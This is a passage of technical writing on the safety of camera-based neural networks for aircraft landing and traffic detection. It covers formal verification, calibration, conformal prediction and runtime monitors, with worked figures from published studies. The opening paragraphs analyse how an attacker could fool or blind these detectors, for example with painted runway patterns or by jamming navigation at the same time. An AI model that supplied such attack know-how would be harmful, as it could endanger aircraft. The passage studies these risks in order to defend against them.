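Several features of aviation help an attacker. Every aircraft with the same software has the same fixed weights, so an attack that works on one copy should work on all of them. An attacker who obtained a unit could test attacks on it for months. Runways stay in place and aircraft approach them along predictable paths, so the attacker also knows roughly what the camera will see. A painted pattern would be present in every frame, and the tracker would confirm the resulting false detection just as it would confirm a traffic cone. An attacker could also blind the camera without knowing anything about the network.

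Motion and distance make an attack harder. A stripe 50 centimetres wide, seen through the 60-degree example lens, covers about two pixels at 1 kilometre and less than one at 3 kilometres, so a fine pattern has no effect until the aircraft is close. An aircraft at 120 knots flies from 1,000 metres to 500 in about eight seconds, and the pattern doubles in size in the image in that time. A larger pattern would work from further away, but airport staff would be more likely to notice it.

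Hiding an aircraft from a detector usually means altering that aircraft. Few pilots would want to make their own aircraft harder to see, but the operator of a hostile drone might.

Other sensors also limit the harm. A false runway would have to match satellite navigation and the runway database, and a transponder receiver would still detect an aircraft whose paint hid it from the camera. But Theau and Ducoffe describe camera-based landing as a backup for when satellite navigation or the instrument landing system is degraded, jammed or unavailable. Someone who can jam those signals could attack the camera at the same time, leaving no independent source to check the camera against. The threat is therefore greatest for an automated landing system that serves as the last source of position, and much smaller for a traffic display that supplements a pilot's lookout.

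### Proving that no error exists

Attacks can serve as tests, but a failed attack doesn't show that the network is safe. Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that no input in a stated set produces a wrong output. For a classifier with score *yₖ* for the correct class *k*, the condition is

$$
y_k(x)>y_j(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in\Omega \text{ and every other class } j
$$

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a network is robust. It may find a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) calls a verifier sound if it confirms a property only when that property holds. A complete verifier would also settle every question, given unlimited time.

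The simplest method replaces each number in the network with an interval. Suppose a neuron calculates ReLU(2*a* − *b* + 0.5), where ReLU is the activation function that turns negative results into zero, *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and *b* lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The smallest result combines the smallest *a* with the largest *b*, and the largest result does the reverse:

$$
\begin{aligned}
2(0.4)-0.4+0.5&=0.9\\
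2(0.6)-0.2+0.5&=1.5
\end{aligned}
$$

Both bounds are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output lies in [0.9, 1.5]. These two calculations cover infinitely many combinations of *a* and *b*. Repeating this for every neuron, layer by layer, gives an interval for each of the network's outputs.

The bounds become too loose when later neurons combine earlier ones. Let a second neuron calculate ReLU(2*a* − *b*), which lies in [0.4, 1.0], and let the next layer subtract it from the first. The true difference is always 0.5. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same *a* and *b*, so it pairs the smallest value of one with the largest value of the other and gives [−0.1, 1.1]. If safety required a positive result, the proof would fail even though the network is safe.

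These errors build up with depth. The first neuron turned inputs that each varied by 0.2 into an output that varied by 0.6, three times as much. If ten layers each tripled the width, the final interval would be nearly 60,000 times as wide as the first.

A tighter method called CROWN replaces the two numbers for each neuron with a pair of linear formulas in the original inputs. In the example, the formulas are 2*a* − *b* + 0.5 and 2*a* − *b*, and subtracting the second from the first gives exactly 0.5. The method still loses some precision at any neuron whose input could be either positive or negative, because ReLU bends at zero and straight lines enclose the bend only loosely. A verifier can remove this looseness by treating the positive and negative cases separately, but 20 such neurons could require about a million combinations.

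Exact proofs quickly come to require too much computation as networks grow. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of object detection in sonar images, calls formal verification of detectors such as YOLOX infeasible in most cases with limited computing resources. It uses attacks as tests instead, but acknowledges that they give no guarantee.

### Proofs for an aircraft taxiing on the ground

Elboher and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, verified a prototype network that classifies objects seen while an aircraft taxis. Its images came from 400 flights recorded for the ATTOL project. The network has about 8,000 neurons and labels greyscale crops of 32 by 32 pixels as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3 per cent).

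The researchers then asked whether each correct answer would survive three kinds of change. For noise, they used the perturbation set already defined. For brightness, they added the same value *b* to every pixel. For contrast, they multiplied each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level μ by a factor *c*:

$$
x=x_0+b,\qquad x=\mu+c\,(x_0-\mu)
$$

The table shows how often they found a proof or a counterexample. The noise and brightness figures cover the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within the 80-hour limit per image, and the contrast figures cover all 1,145.

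| Change | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.05 | 21% | 30% | 49% | 315 s |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 1% | 76% | 23% | 1,887 s |
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 98% | 2% | None | 80 s |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 87% | 13% | None | 84 s |
| Contrast up to 10% | 96% | 4% | None | 19 s |
| Contrast up to 50% | 73% | 27% | None | 29 s |
| Contrast up to 90% | 21% | 79% | Under 1% | 64 s |

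Noise is much harder to withstand than a change in brightness or contrast because it can alter all 1,024 pixels independently, while the other two have one unknown each. The set of all noise patterns that change each pixel by up to 0.1 contains every brightness change of up to 0.1, along with a vast number of patterns that a camera would almost never produce by chance.

The verifier had up to six and a quarter hours per question and left about half the noise questions at 0.05 unanswered, so the network could be robust on anywhere from 21 to 70 per cent of the images. A proof of robustness to a large change also covers smaller changes, and a counterexample for a small change also rules out robustness to larger ones. Elboher and colleagues used this to settle 59 per cent of the noise and brightness questions without running the verifier.

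The brightness results are encouraging, but the formula can raise a bright pixel's value above the maximum a camera can record. A real camera would record the maximum instead and lose detail, so the proofs don't cover overexposure. Airbus does not intend to use this network in its products.

### Bounds on the position of a runway box

A detector needs a different kind of proof because its box can shift slightly and still be useful. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, require the predicted box's overlap with the true runway box, measured as IoU, to stay above 0.5 even in the worst case. They first use a standard verifier to calculate an interval for each edge of the predicted box, then work out the lowest IoU that those intervals allow.

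Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and each edge of the predicted box could be up to 2 pixels out in either direction. The worst case is the smallest box, 36 by 16 pixels, which lies entirely inside the true one:

$$
\text{IoU}_{\min}=\frac{36\times16}{40\times20}=\frac{576}{800}=0.72
$$

Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a much worse answer. It calculates that the predicted box has an area between 576 and 1,056 and shares between 576 and 800 with the true box. It then combines the smallest shared area with the largest predicted box, as if both could occur together:

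$$
\frac{576}{800+1056-576}=0.45
$$

The proof now fails at the threshold of 0.5 because, as in the two-neuron example, the calculation treats connected quantities as independent. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by showing that IoU falls as each edge moves away from its true position, wherever the other edges are. The lowest IoU must therefore occur at a combination of extreme edge positions, and there are few enough combinations to check directly.

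They tested the method on 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavík in clear weather, taken between 0.33 and 1.08 nautical miles (600 to 2,000 metres) from the runway. The images measured 256 by 256 pixels. The network had three convolutional layers and, going by the layer sizes given, about 900,000 neurons. The table gives the share of boxes proved stable with edge intervals from CROWN. The second column converts each change to levels on the 0 to 255 scale, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1.

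| Change | Brightness levels | Proved with ordinary interval arithmetic for IoU | Proved with exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.0004 | 0.1 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise up to 0.0008 | 0.2 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness up to 0.004 | 1 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness up to 0.008 | 2 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast up to 1% | At most 3 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast up to 3% | At most 8 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

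Plain interval bounds through the network itself proved none of the boxes stable.

The exact IoU calculation is a clear improvement and adds negligible computing time, but the image changes it covers are tiny. Noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of the smallest change in pixel value that an 8-bit camera can record. The unproved boxes may be stable, because CROWN's edge intervals may still be too wide. The network always outputs exactly one box, so these proofs can't address the more dangerous error of missing the runway.

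Stability varied along the approach. Under a brightness change of half a level, the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 in one of the more distant images. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the network at long range, although loose bounds could account for part of the drop.

A complete landing system also needs proofs for its later stages. For comparison, Cohen's group cites work by Kouvaros and colleagues on a network that finds key points on the runway. Cohen's group proved every box stable for noise up to 0.0002, but the key-point results held for every image only up to 0.00000001. A guarantee covering both networks can be no larger than the smaller figure.

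### Larger networks and image-based controllers

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The Airbus prototype had about 8,000, and the Reykjavík detector had roughly a hundred times more. But the proofs for the Reykjavík detector used approximate bounds and noise more than a hundred times smaller than in the taxiing study. The practical limit therefore depends on the network, the size of the change to the image and the precision of the method.

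An annual competition tracks how that limit is moving. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how 13 verifiers competed, with results presented in July 2026. One of the older tasks uses ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that recommend turns to avoid other aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers as input, not an image. Verifying their properties originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. The contest now allows 116 seconds for each.

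Other tasks are closer to airborne vision. In one, researchers try to determine whether a simplified YOLO detector, given 52-by-52-pixel images, still finds the object with at least one box after any allowed change. In another, they try to determine how a classifier with 138 million weights responds to changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. But a 512-by-512 tile from the traffic detector described earlier has almost a hundred times as many pixels as each image in the YOLO task.

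The contest also includes a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. To make verification possible, researchers replaced the camera with a second network that generates a picture of the taxiway. Its inputs are the aircraft's heading error and distance from the centreline, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network therefore has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The verifier checks whether, over a range of positions and headings, the controller's output stays within a stated margin of the value given by a linear formula.

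This approach covers aircraft positions that nobody has photographed, and it relates the proof to the aircraft's movement. But it covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce a puddle or a vehicle on the taxiway, the proof doesn't apply to images that contain one.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One set of networks in the contest classifies small photographs into ten everyday categories. The standard version trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels was right on 83.5 per cent of ordinary test images, and a verifier proved that it would stay right on 66.0 per cent under any such change. For changes of eight levels, those figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A traffic detector that lost this much accuracy would probably miss far more aircraft through ordinary errors than its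 robustness would keep it from missing under attack.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The worst did so 955 times and the winner once. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers use limited precision. A proof for the original network also doesn't automatically hold for the 8-bit version that runs on a flight computer. Ladner and colleagues hope that future verifiers will produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would be more suitable as certification evidence.

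Statistical testing is an alternative for networks that are too large to verify. Levy and Perl describe RoMA, a method that applies random changes to an image, records the highest score given to any wrong class, and fits a normal distribution to estimate how often that score would cross a threshold. On ACAS Xu networks, the estimates came within 1 per cent of exact counts and took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method. RoMA does not need access to the weights, but it depends on the scores fitting the distribution. It also does not cover attacks, since an attacker can choose a harmful change that random sampling would miss.

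### Fog, unfamiliar aircraft and camera position

A proof about pixel noise gives almost no assurance about fog. Suppose a runway has a brightness of 0.5 and the grass beside it 0.3. A simple model of even fog keeps a fraction *t* of the original light and replaces the rest with the brightness *A* of the fog:

$$
x=A+t\,(x_0-A)
$$

With *A* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.7, the runway brightens to 0.59 and the grass to 0.45. The runway is still visible, but the grass has changed by 0.15, which is 375 times the noise in the first row of the Reykjavík table.

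Enlarging the noise set doesn't solve this. At a noise level of 0.1, the set includes an image in which runway and grass both have the value 0.4, so the runway can't be seen. No detector could pass a test on that set, even one that works well in fog.

The better approach is to describe the fog directly. Its formula is the one Elboher and colleagues used for contrast, with the fog's brightness in place of the grey level μ, so a verifier could handle uniform fog as a change with one unknown. Real fog is harder to model because it hides distant objects more than near ones, so the formula would need a distance for every pixel. Blur can be handled in the same way as uniform fog if the set of images to be checked consists of blends between the original image and a blurred copy. Such proofs cover large changes that a camera will meet in use.

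Changes in camera position are harder still, because they move edges across the image. One task in the competition covers camera movements of up to 0.01 millimetres and rotations of up to 0.00025 degrees. Theau and Ducoffe's tests include 15 degrees of roll, which is 60,000 times larger than that rotation. They suggest using their search to find the most dangerous angles, then checking those with an exact verifier. In ten rounds, the search reduced the range of angles by more than 80 per cent. But its mathematical guarantee assumes that the position error changes smoothly with the angle. If the network suddenly stops detecting the runway or selects a different one, the error jumps and the guarantee no longer applies.

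Even a perfect robustness proof covers only specified changes to an existing image. Changing the brightness, blur or camera angle of a Cessna photograph cannot produce an image of an unfamiliar aircraft type, so the proof does not establish how the network will respond to that type. Similarly, proofs for 40 runway images from Reykjavík give no assurance about the network's performance on an unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach.

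A proof about one image also doesn't show whether an error would endanger the aircraft. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) searched for failures of the whole landing instead. They connected a camera-based runway estimator and a flight controller to a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58, wrote requirements for a safe landing, checked them against real flight data, and used a search program to look for landings that broke them. A search like this can find combinations of small errors that no single-image proof would reveal, but it doesn't prove that there are no others.

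Engineers therefore need several kinds of evidence. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) include robustness to disturbed inputs and formal methods in the evidence they recommend, but they do not specify how much evidence would be enough for a given level of risk.

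## What the network's confidence score means

A robustness proof covers only images chosen before the flight. In flight, the software has to rely on the network's confidence score for each detection. A pilot who saw a score of 0.9 would probably assume that nine in ten such detections are real. That holds only if the developers have checked the scores against actual results and corrected them where necessary.

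### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier usually produces one raw score for each class, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax formula converts the raw scores *v* into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$
p_i=\frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}
$$

Suppose the raw scores are 4 for fixed-wing aircraft, 1 for rotorcraft and 0 for no object. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the confidence score for fixed-wing aircraft is 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.94.

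These values look like probabilities, but the formula would produce such values even from a network with random weights. Doubling the raw scores to 8, 2 and 0 would raise the top value from 0.94 to 0.997 without changing how often the network is right.

Training tends to push scores up in this way. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident. In one of the paper's experiments, this stage reduced the error on test images from 29 to 27 per cent but made the scores less accurate as probabilities.

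Detectors may calculate their confidence scores differently. The YOLO runway detectors in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) multiply an "objectness" score, for whether the box contains any object, by a class score. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the confidence is 0.72. Zouzou and colleagues warn that this product can overstate or understate the real uncertainty.

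### Calibration

A network is calibrated if, for every score *p*, a fraction *p* of the predictions with that score are correct. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.9 and only 780 of them are correct. The gap between score and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12, and there are 220 false alarms instead of the 100 expected from a calibrated detector.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such gaps over the whole range of scores. Developers sort the predictions into bins by score, calculate the gap in each bin, and average the gaps according to the number of predictions in each:

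$$
\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b-\text{average score}_b\bigr|
$$

If the same detector also gave 3,000 detections a score of 0.6, and 1,860 were correct, the gap in that bin would be 0.02. The ECE would be (1,000 × 0.12 + 3,000 × 0.02) / 4,000 = 0.045, which is much smaller than the 0.12 gap among the detections a pilot is most likely to trust.

By contrast, small bins inflate the ECE. With only 20 detections in a bin, even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 would show an average gap of about 0.05 by chance. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance gaps don't cancel out. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues warn in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that ECE estimates can be strongly biased.

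*Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) measures the calibration of object detectors using precision instead of the share of correct classifications. A detection counts as correct only if its box also overlaps the real object enough, as measured by intersection over union (IoU), so the same score can be calibrated when the required IoU is 0.5 and overconfident when it is 0.75. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes another measure that includes the IoU itself and penalises confident detections with badly placed boxes.

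An overall calibration figure can also hide errors that depend on object size, a problem that *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) investigates. Suppose 1,000 detections score 0.9, and 800 of them show large, nearby aircraft while 200 show small, distant ones. If 784 of the large detections and 116 of the small ones are correct, the total is 900 and the calibration looks perfect. But only 58 per cent of the small detections, which would give the earliest warning, are correct. A traffic detector therefore needs separate calibration figures for different sizes and backgrounds.

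### Temperature scaling

The simplest common correction divides every raw score by the same number *T*, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$
p_i=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}
$$

| Class | Raw score | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 4 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Rotorcraft | 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| No object | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Dividing the raw scores by the temperature *T* keeps their ranking the same, so the network predicts the same class as before. To choose *T*, developers run the trained network on labelled images held back from training and find the temperature that gives the lowest loss. This search takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, and in flight the method adds only one division per raw score.

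In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a network that recognised 200 bird species from 9.2 to 1.9 per cent. A more flexible method, with about 40,000 adjustable numbers instead of temperature scaling's one, raised the ECE to 21.1 per cent because it fitted the peculiarities of the 2,897 images used to adjust it.

Temperature scaling can also fail if the held-back set is too small. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the network happens to classify every held-back image correctly, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which would make the network completely certain of every answer. One safeguard they suggest is equivalent to never letting *T* fall below 1.

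The network may also need less correction than the 2017 results suggest. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 classifiers of everyday photographs and found several newer families well calibrated, including a convolutional one. But calibration error generally grew when the images were blurred or otherwise degraded. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) found that the object detectors it examined were miscalibrated, though recalibration improved them.

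Temperature scaling doesn't help a detector find more hazards. If the only classes are "runway" and "no runway", any threshold on the corrected scale gives the same misses and false alarms as some threshold on the original scale. A single temperature also can't correct a detector that is overconfident about small aircraft and underconfident about large ones.

### Poor images and missing training data

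A low score can have two causes that call for different remedies. One is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from the image itself. More training images won't help a network identify a helicopter that covers one pixel, but a sharper camera, another sensor or a shorter distance might.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. A large, sharp image of an unusual aircraft may contain all the information a person needs to identify it, but the training data may have included nothing similar. More data can reduce this kind of uncertainty. Zouzou (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Autonomous Vision-Based Landing*, gives the shortage of night images in the LARD runway dataset as an example.

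A softmax score of 0.5 could mean that the image is ambiguous or that it is unlike the training data. An unfamiliar object may still receive 0.99, so a high score can't show that an image resembles the training data. Detecting unfamiliar images requires a separate monitor.

### Ensembles and learned uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of networks, trained separately or as variants of one design, that all process the same image. If five networks each give an object a score of 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous. If their scores are 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the training data didn't settle how to classify such an image. Agreement is less informative, because networks trained on the same images can share a mistake. Five networks trained on Daedalean's data might all have classified traffic cones as helicopters.

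The main drawback is the extra computing time. For the traffic detector described earlier, five networks would raise the estimated load from 2–5 trillion operations per second per camera to 10–25 trillion. A processor working through 54 tiles a second would have 3.7 milliseconds for each network on each tile, instead of 18.5. A related method runs one network several times, with different parts switched off at random each time. This saves memory, but ten runs take about ten times as long as one.

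Another option is to train one network to predict its own error. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, applied this to runway corners in work that Airbus funded. For each coordinate of a corner, their network predicts a position μ and a standard deviation σ. If the true position is *y*, the usual loss for this kind of prediction is, apart from a constant,

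$$
L=\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma
$$

For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 if the network predicts σ = 1, 1.2 for σ = 2, and 1.5 for σ = 4. Training therefore pushes σ towards the typical size of the error. The position calculation can then give less weight to the corners with the largest σ.

This adds only one small layer to the network. Valentin and colleagues ran their networks at 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop, although each image was a small crop that already contained the runway. The smallest network had an average error of 0.8 pixels and typically predicted a σ of about 1 pixel. It was slightly overconfident, and the researchers suggest increasing every σ by about 20 per cent in safety-critical systems. Without that correction, about 90 per cent of the true positions would fall within two standard deviations of the prediction, instead of 95 per cent.

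They measured this on images chosen at random from the same collection as the training images, so many of the test runways were probably familiar. Daedalean's much larger errors on unfamiliar runways suggest that a σ learned this way could be far too small at a new airport. Valentin and colleagues caution that the network may be highly confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data. Cima and colleagues also consider learned uncertainty meaningful only for images similar to the training data.

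### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the output of a finished network, using the errors it made on held-back data. It requires no retraining and doesn't assume that errors follow a normal distribution. For one edge of a runway box, it works as follows:

1. Developers hold back labelled images that they did not use in training. Suppose these contain 99 runways that the network detects.
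2. For each detection, they measure how many pixels the true edge lies outside the predicted edge. The value is negative if the true edge lies inside.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate α, here 10 per cent, and sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. They then take the error at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up if necessary, which is the 90th.
4. If that error is 6 pixels, the software moves the corresponding edge of every new box outwards by 6 pixels.

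The new image adds a hundredth error. If it is equally likely to fall at any position among the hundred, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th calibration error. In general, if *C(X)* is the widened prediction for image *X* and *Y* is the true answer, the guarantee is

$$
P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha
$$

A box has four edges, so Zouzou and colleagues allow each edge a failure rate of α/4, which keeps the chance that at least one fails to no more than α. Stricter targets need more calibration data. For 99.9 per cent coverage of all four edges, developers need at least 3,999 matched detections, because with fewer the required position would be past the end of the ranked list of calibration errors.

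The method can also produce a set of classes. The error for each calibration image is then 1 minus the true class's score. If the required error is 0.85, the software includes every class with a score of at least 0.15. The scores in the last column of the temperature table would then give the set "fixed-wing aircraft or rotorcraft". A set that also included "no object" would show that the system couldn't rule out a false alarm.

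### Results on runway detection

Zouzou and colleagues tested the method on two YOLO detectors with the LARD dataset. They set aside 2,315 real and synthetic images, 80 per cent for calibration and 20 per cent (about 463) for testing. They chose α = 0.3, so at least 70 per cent of the widened boxes should contain the entire runway. This matters because the position calculation becomes unreliable if the box contains fewer than three of the runway's corners.

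The researchers compared margins of a fixed number of pixels with margins proportional to the box's size. The enlargement in the table is the average increase in the box's linear size, and average precision uses an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector and margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per edge | Enlargement | Average precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 16% | 96.9 → 92.7 |
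| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 13% | 96.9 → 96.2 |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 13% | 98.1 → 95.1 |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 11% | 98.1 → 96.7 |

All four versions exceeded the 70 per cent target. Zouzou and colleagues attribute the excess to the cautious way they divided α among the edges. With about 463 test images, each coverage figure has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points, so the differences between the versions may be due to chance.

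When the researchers counted a detection as correct only if its box also contained the whole runway, the original detectors had an average precision of about 1 per cent, compared with 53 to 57 per cent for the versions with widened boxes. Nearly every original box therefore cut off part of the runway, despite the detectors' high scores on the usual measure.

Fixed margins work badly for distant runways. With YOLOv5's fixed margins, a box 20 pixels wide and 10 high would grow to about 41 by 24, nearly five times its original area. Even if the original box fitted the runway perfectly, the enlarged one would have an IoU of only 0.2 with the runway and would count as a false alarm. This probably explains why fixed margins reduced average precision more than proportional ones did.

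A target of 70 per cent is useful for demonstrating the method but far too low for landing an aircraft. A lower α would give higher coverage and larger boxes. The coverage figure also excludes missed runways, because the researchers calculated the calibration errors only from boxes that overlapped a runway with an IoU of at least 0.5. If a detector found 90 per cent of runways and its boxes contained the whole runway in 75 per cent of those cases, it would capture only 67.5 per cent of all runways in full.

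### When flight differs from the calibration data

The coverage guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so any of them could equally well have been the new one. Images drawn at random from one collection meet this condition, but frames from a landing video do not, because each closely resembles the one before. Zouzou therefore uses conformal prediction only to evaluate detectors on separate images and does not claim a guarantee for continuous video. In video, coverage of 75 per cent could mean that the box is too small in a quarter of the frames on every approach, or in every frame on a quarter of approaches.

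The guarantee also holds only on average across all conditions. If 90 per cent of images are taken by day and 10 per cent at night, coverage of 95 per cent by day and 45 per cent at night still averages 90 per cent. Developers can calibrate day and night separately, but they need enough images of each and a reliable way to choose the right margin in flight.

Calibrated scores, like precision, depend on how common aircraft are. Suppose detections with a score of 0.9 were correct nine times in ten on the calibration data. If aircraft are 100 times rarer in flight, relative to empty sky, than in that data, only about 8 per cent of detections with that score would be real. Developers can correct for this if they know how often the system will encounter other aircraft, but that varies with the route and the time of day.

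### Choosing the threshold

Zouzou illustrates the effect of the reporting threshold with an example of three runways and five predicted boxes. A box counts as correct only if it contains the entire runway and fits it closely enough.

| Threshold | Runways found | Runways missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
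| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 67% |

Lowering the threshold cannot remove a runway already found, but it can add false alarms without finding another, as it does when lowered from 0.9 to 0.7.

If the scores are calibrated, developers can base the threshold on the harm each error causes. Reporting a detection reduces the expected harm when

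$$
p>\frac{H_{\text{false alarm}}}{H_{\text{false alarm}}+H_{\text{miss}}}
$$

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. But at that score, about 49 reports in 50 would be false, and a pilot who received that many false alarms would soon ignore the reports. The harm from each false alarm therefore depends on how many others there are, which the formula leaves out. A developer might use a low threshold for detections sent to the tracker and a higher one for warnings to the pilot.

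### Objects with no score

One of Zouzou's three runways remains undetected at every threshold in the table. A lower threshold would recover a missed runway if the network drew a suitable box but gave it a low score, though not if it drew no suitable box at all.

Calibration usually covers only the boxes that a detector returns. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) compares confidence scores with precision because missed objects have no score. In a test with 100 aircraft, a detector that returns 50 boxes, each with a score of 0.9, is perfectly calibrated if 45 of them are correct, even though it misses the other 55 aircraft.

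*A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) calls the usual definition of calibration incomplete and assigns a score of 0 to every location where the detector draws no box. Each missed aircraft then counts as a calibration error, because the detector gave zero probability to an object that was there. This improves the test, but it doesn't warn the pilot in flight.

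When the detector reports nothing, that may also be weak evidence that the sky is clear. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an aircraft is in view, and the detector has AirTrack's recall of 46 per cent per frame. If false alarms are rare and the detector reports nothing in one frame, that chance falls only to about 0.54 per cent.

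## Monitors for unfamiliar images and fallback systems

When a detector reports nothing, the sky may be empty, or the image may be unlike anything the network was developed and tested on. Engineers call such an image an out-of-distribution input, and the network's measured accuracy cannot be assumed to hold for it. Some systems therefore include a runtime monitor, which checks during flight whether the network's input or output can be trusted. When the monitor finds a problem, it can withhold the output, warn the pilot or hand control to a simpler system.

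### Checks on operating conditions

The simplest monitor doesn't use the image. It compares altitude, speed, position and time of day with the limits in the operational design domain (ODD) and triggers when a value falls outside them. Daedalean's landing system takes a rough position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, then checks whether the aircraft is inside the permitted approach area. It also uses the runway database to check whether any runway could be in view. If this check had been running in Florida, it should have rejected the river with two bridges that the system tracked as a runway while flying between airports.

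A monitor that checks flight conditions against a list of permitted ranges misses any condition that is not on the list. An aircraft flying at a permitted height at noon may still enter smoke or have an insect on its camera lens. The training data can also lack a combination of conditions, such as low sun over snow, even when each value is within its limits.

A fleet's flights can all stay within the limits and still differ as a group from the development data, for example if most take place at dawn when most test images show midday. Cima and colleagues propose statistical tests that compare the spread of recorded values with the expected spread. These tests need many recorded values, so they don't work on a single frame.

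The limits also cause false alarms because they only approximate the conditions in which the network works. In Florida, a strict check of the sun's height would have withheld guidance on the last landing, when the system failed, but also on the approaches after sunset when it worked.

### Measures of image quality

Other monitors calculate a few numbers from the pixels and trigger when one leaves an accepted range. Developers take that range from the visual requirements or from the development images. Brightness is the average pixel level, and contrast is the standard deviation of the grey levels. Entropy measures how varied the levels are. If a share *pₖ* of the pixels has grey level *k*, the entropy in bits is

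$$
H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k
$$

An image with a single grey level has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. The software has to calculate brightness and contrast before normalising the image, because normalisation gives every frame the same average and spread.

Averages over a whole frame can hide a local problem. If glare whites out one of the traffic detector's 54 tiles and the rest have an average brightness of 0.50, the average for the frame rises only to 0.51. A separate check on each tile would find the glare and show where the detector can't see traffic. But a tile of clear blue sky, the easiest background for spotting an aircraft, has low contrast and low entropy, much like a tile of fog. A monitor that rejected all such tiles would raise constant false alarms in good weather.

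Brightness, contrast and entropy depend only on how many pixels have each grey level, so randomly shuffling the pixels of a runway image would leave all three unchanged. Cima and colleagues also suggest measures based on how often two grey levels occur side by side, which shuffling would change. These measures still describe texture more than content, so a well-lit image of a traffic cone would probably pass. Daedalean's safety assessment gives no detection or false-alarm rates for its position and image-quality checks.

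### Learned detectors of unfamiliar images

Even a single tile contains too many numbers for ordinary statistical tests, so a learned monitor first compresses the image into a shorter description and then checks whether that description is typical. If it isn't, the image is probably unfamiliar. A typical description is weaker evidence that the image is familiar, because the compression may have discarded the detail that made the image unusual.

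An autoencoder is a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs familiar kinds of image well, so the monitor raises an alarm when the average difference between the original and the reconstruction is large. Developers might set the threshold so that 1 per cent of familiar tiles exceed it. If errors in different tiles were independent, at least one of the 54 tiles would trigger a false alarm in 42 per cent of frames.

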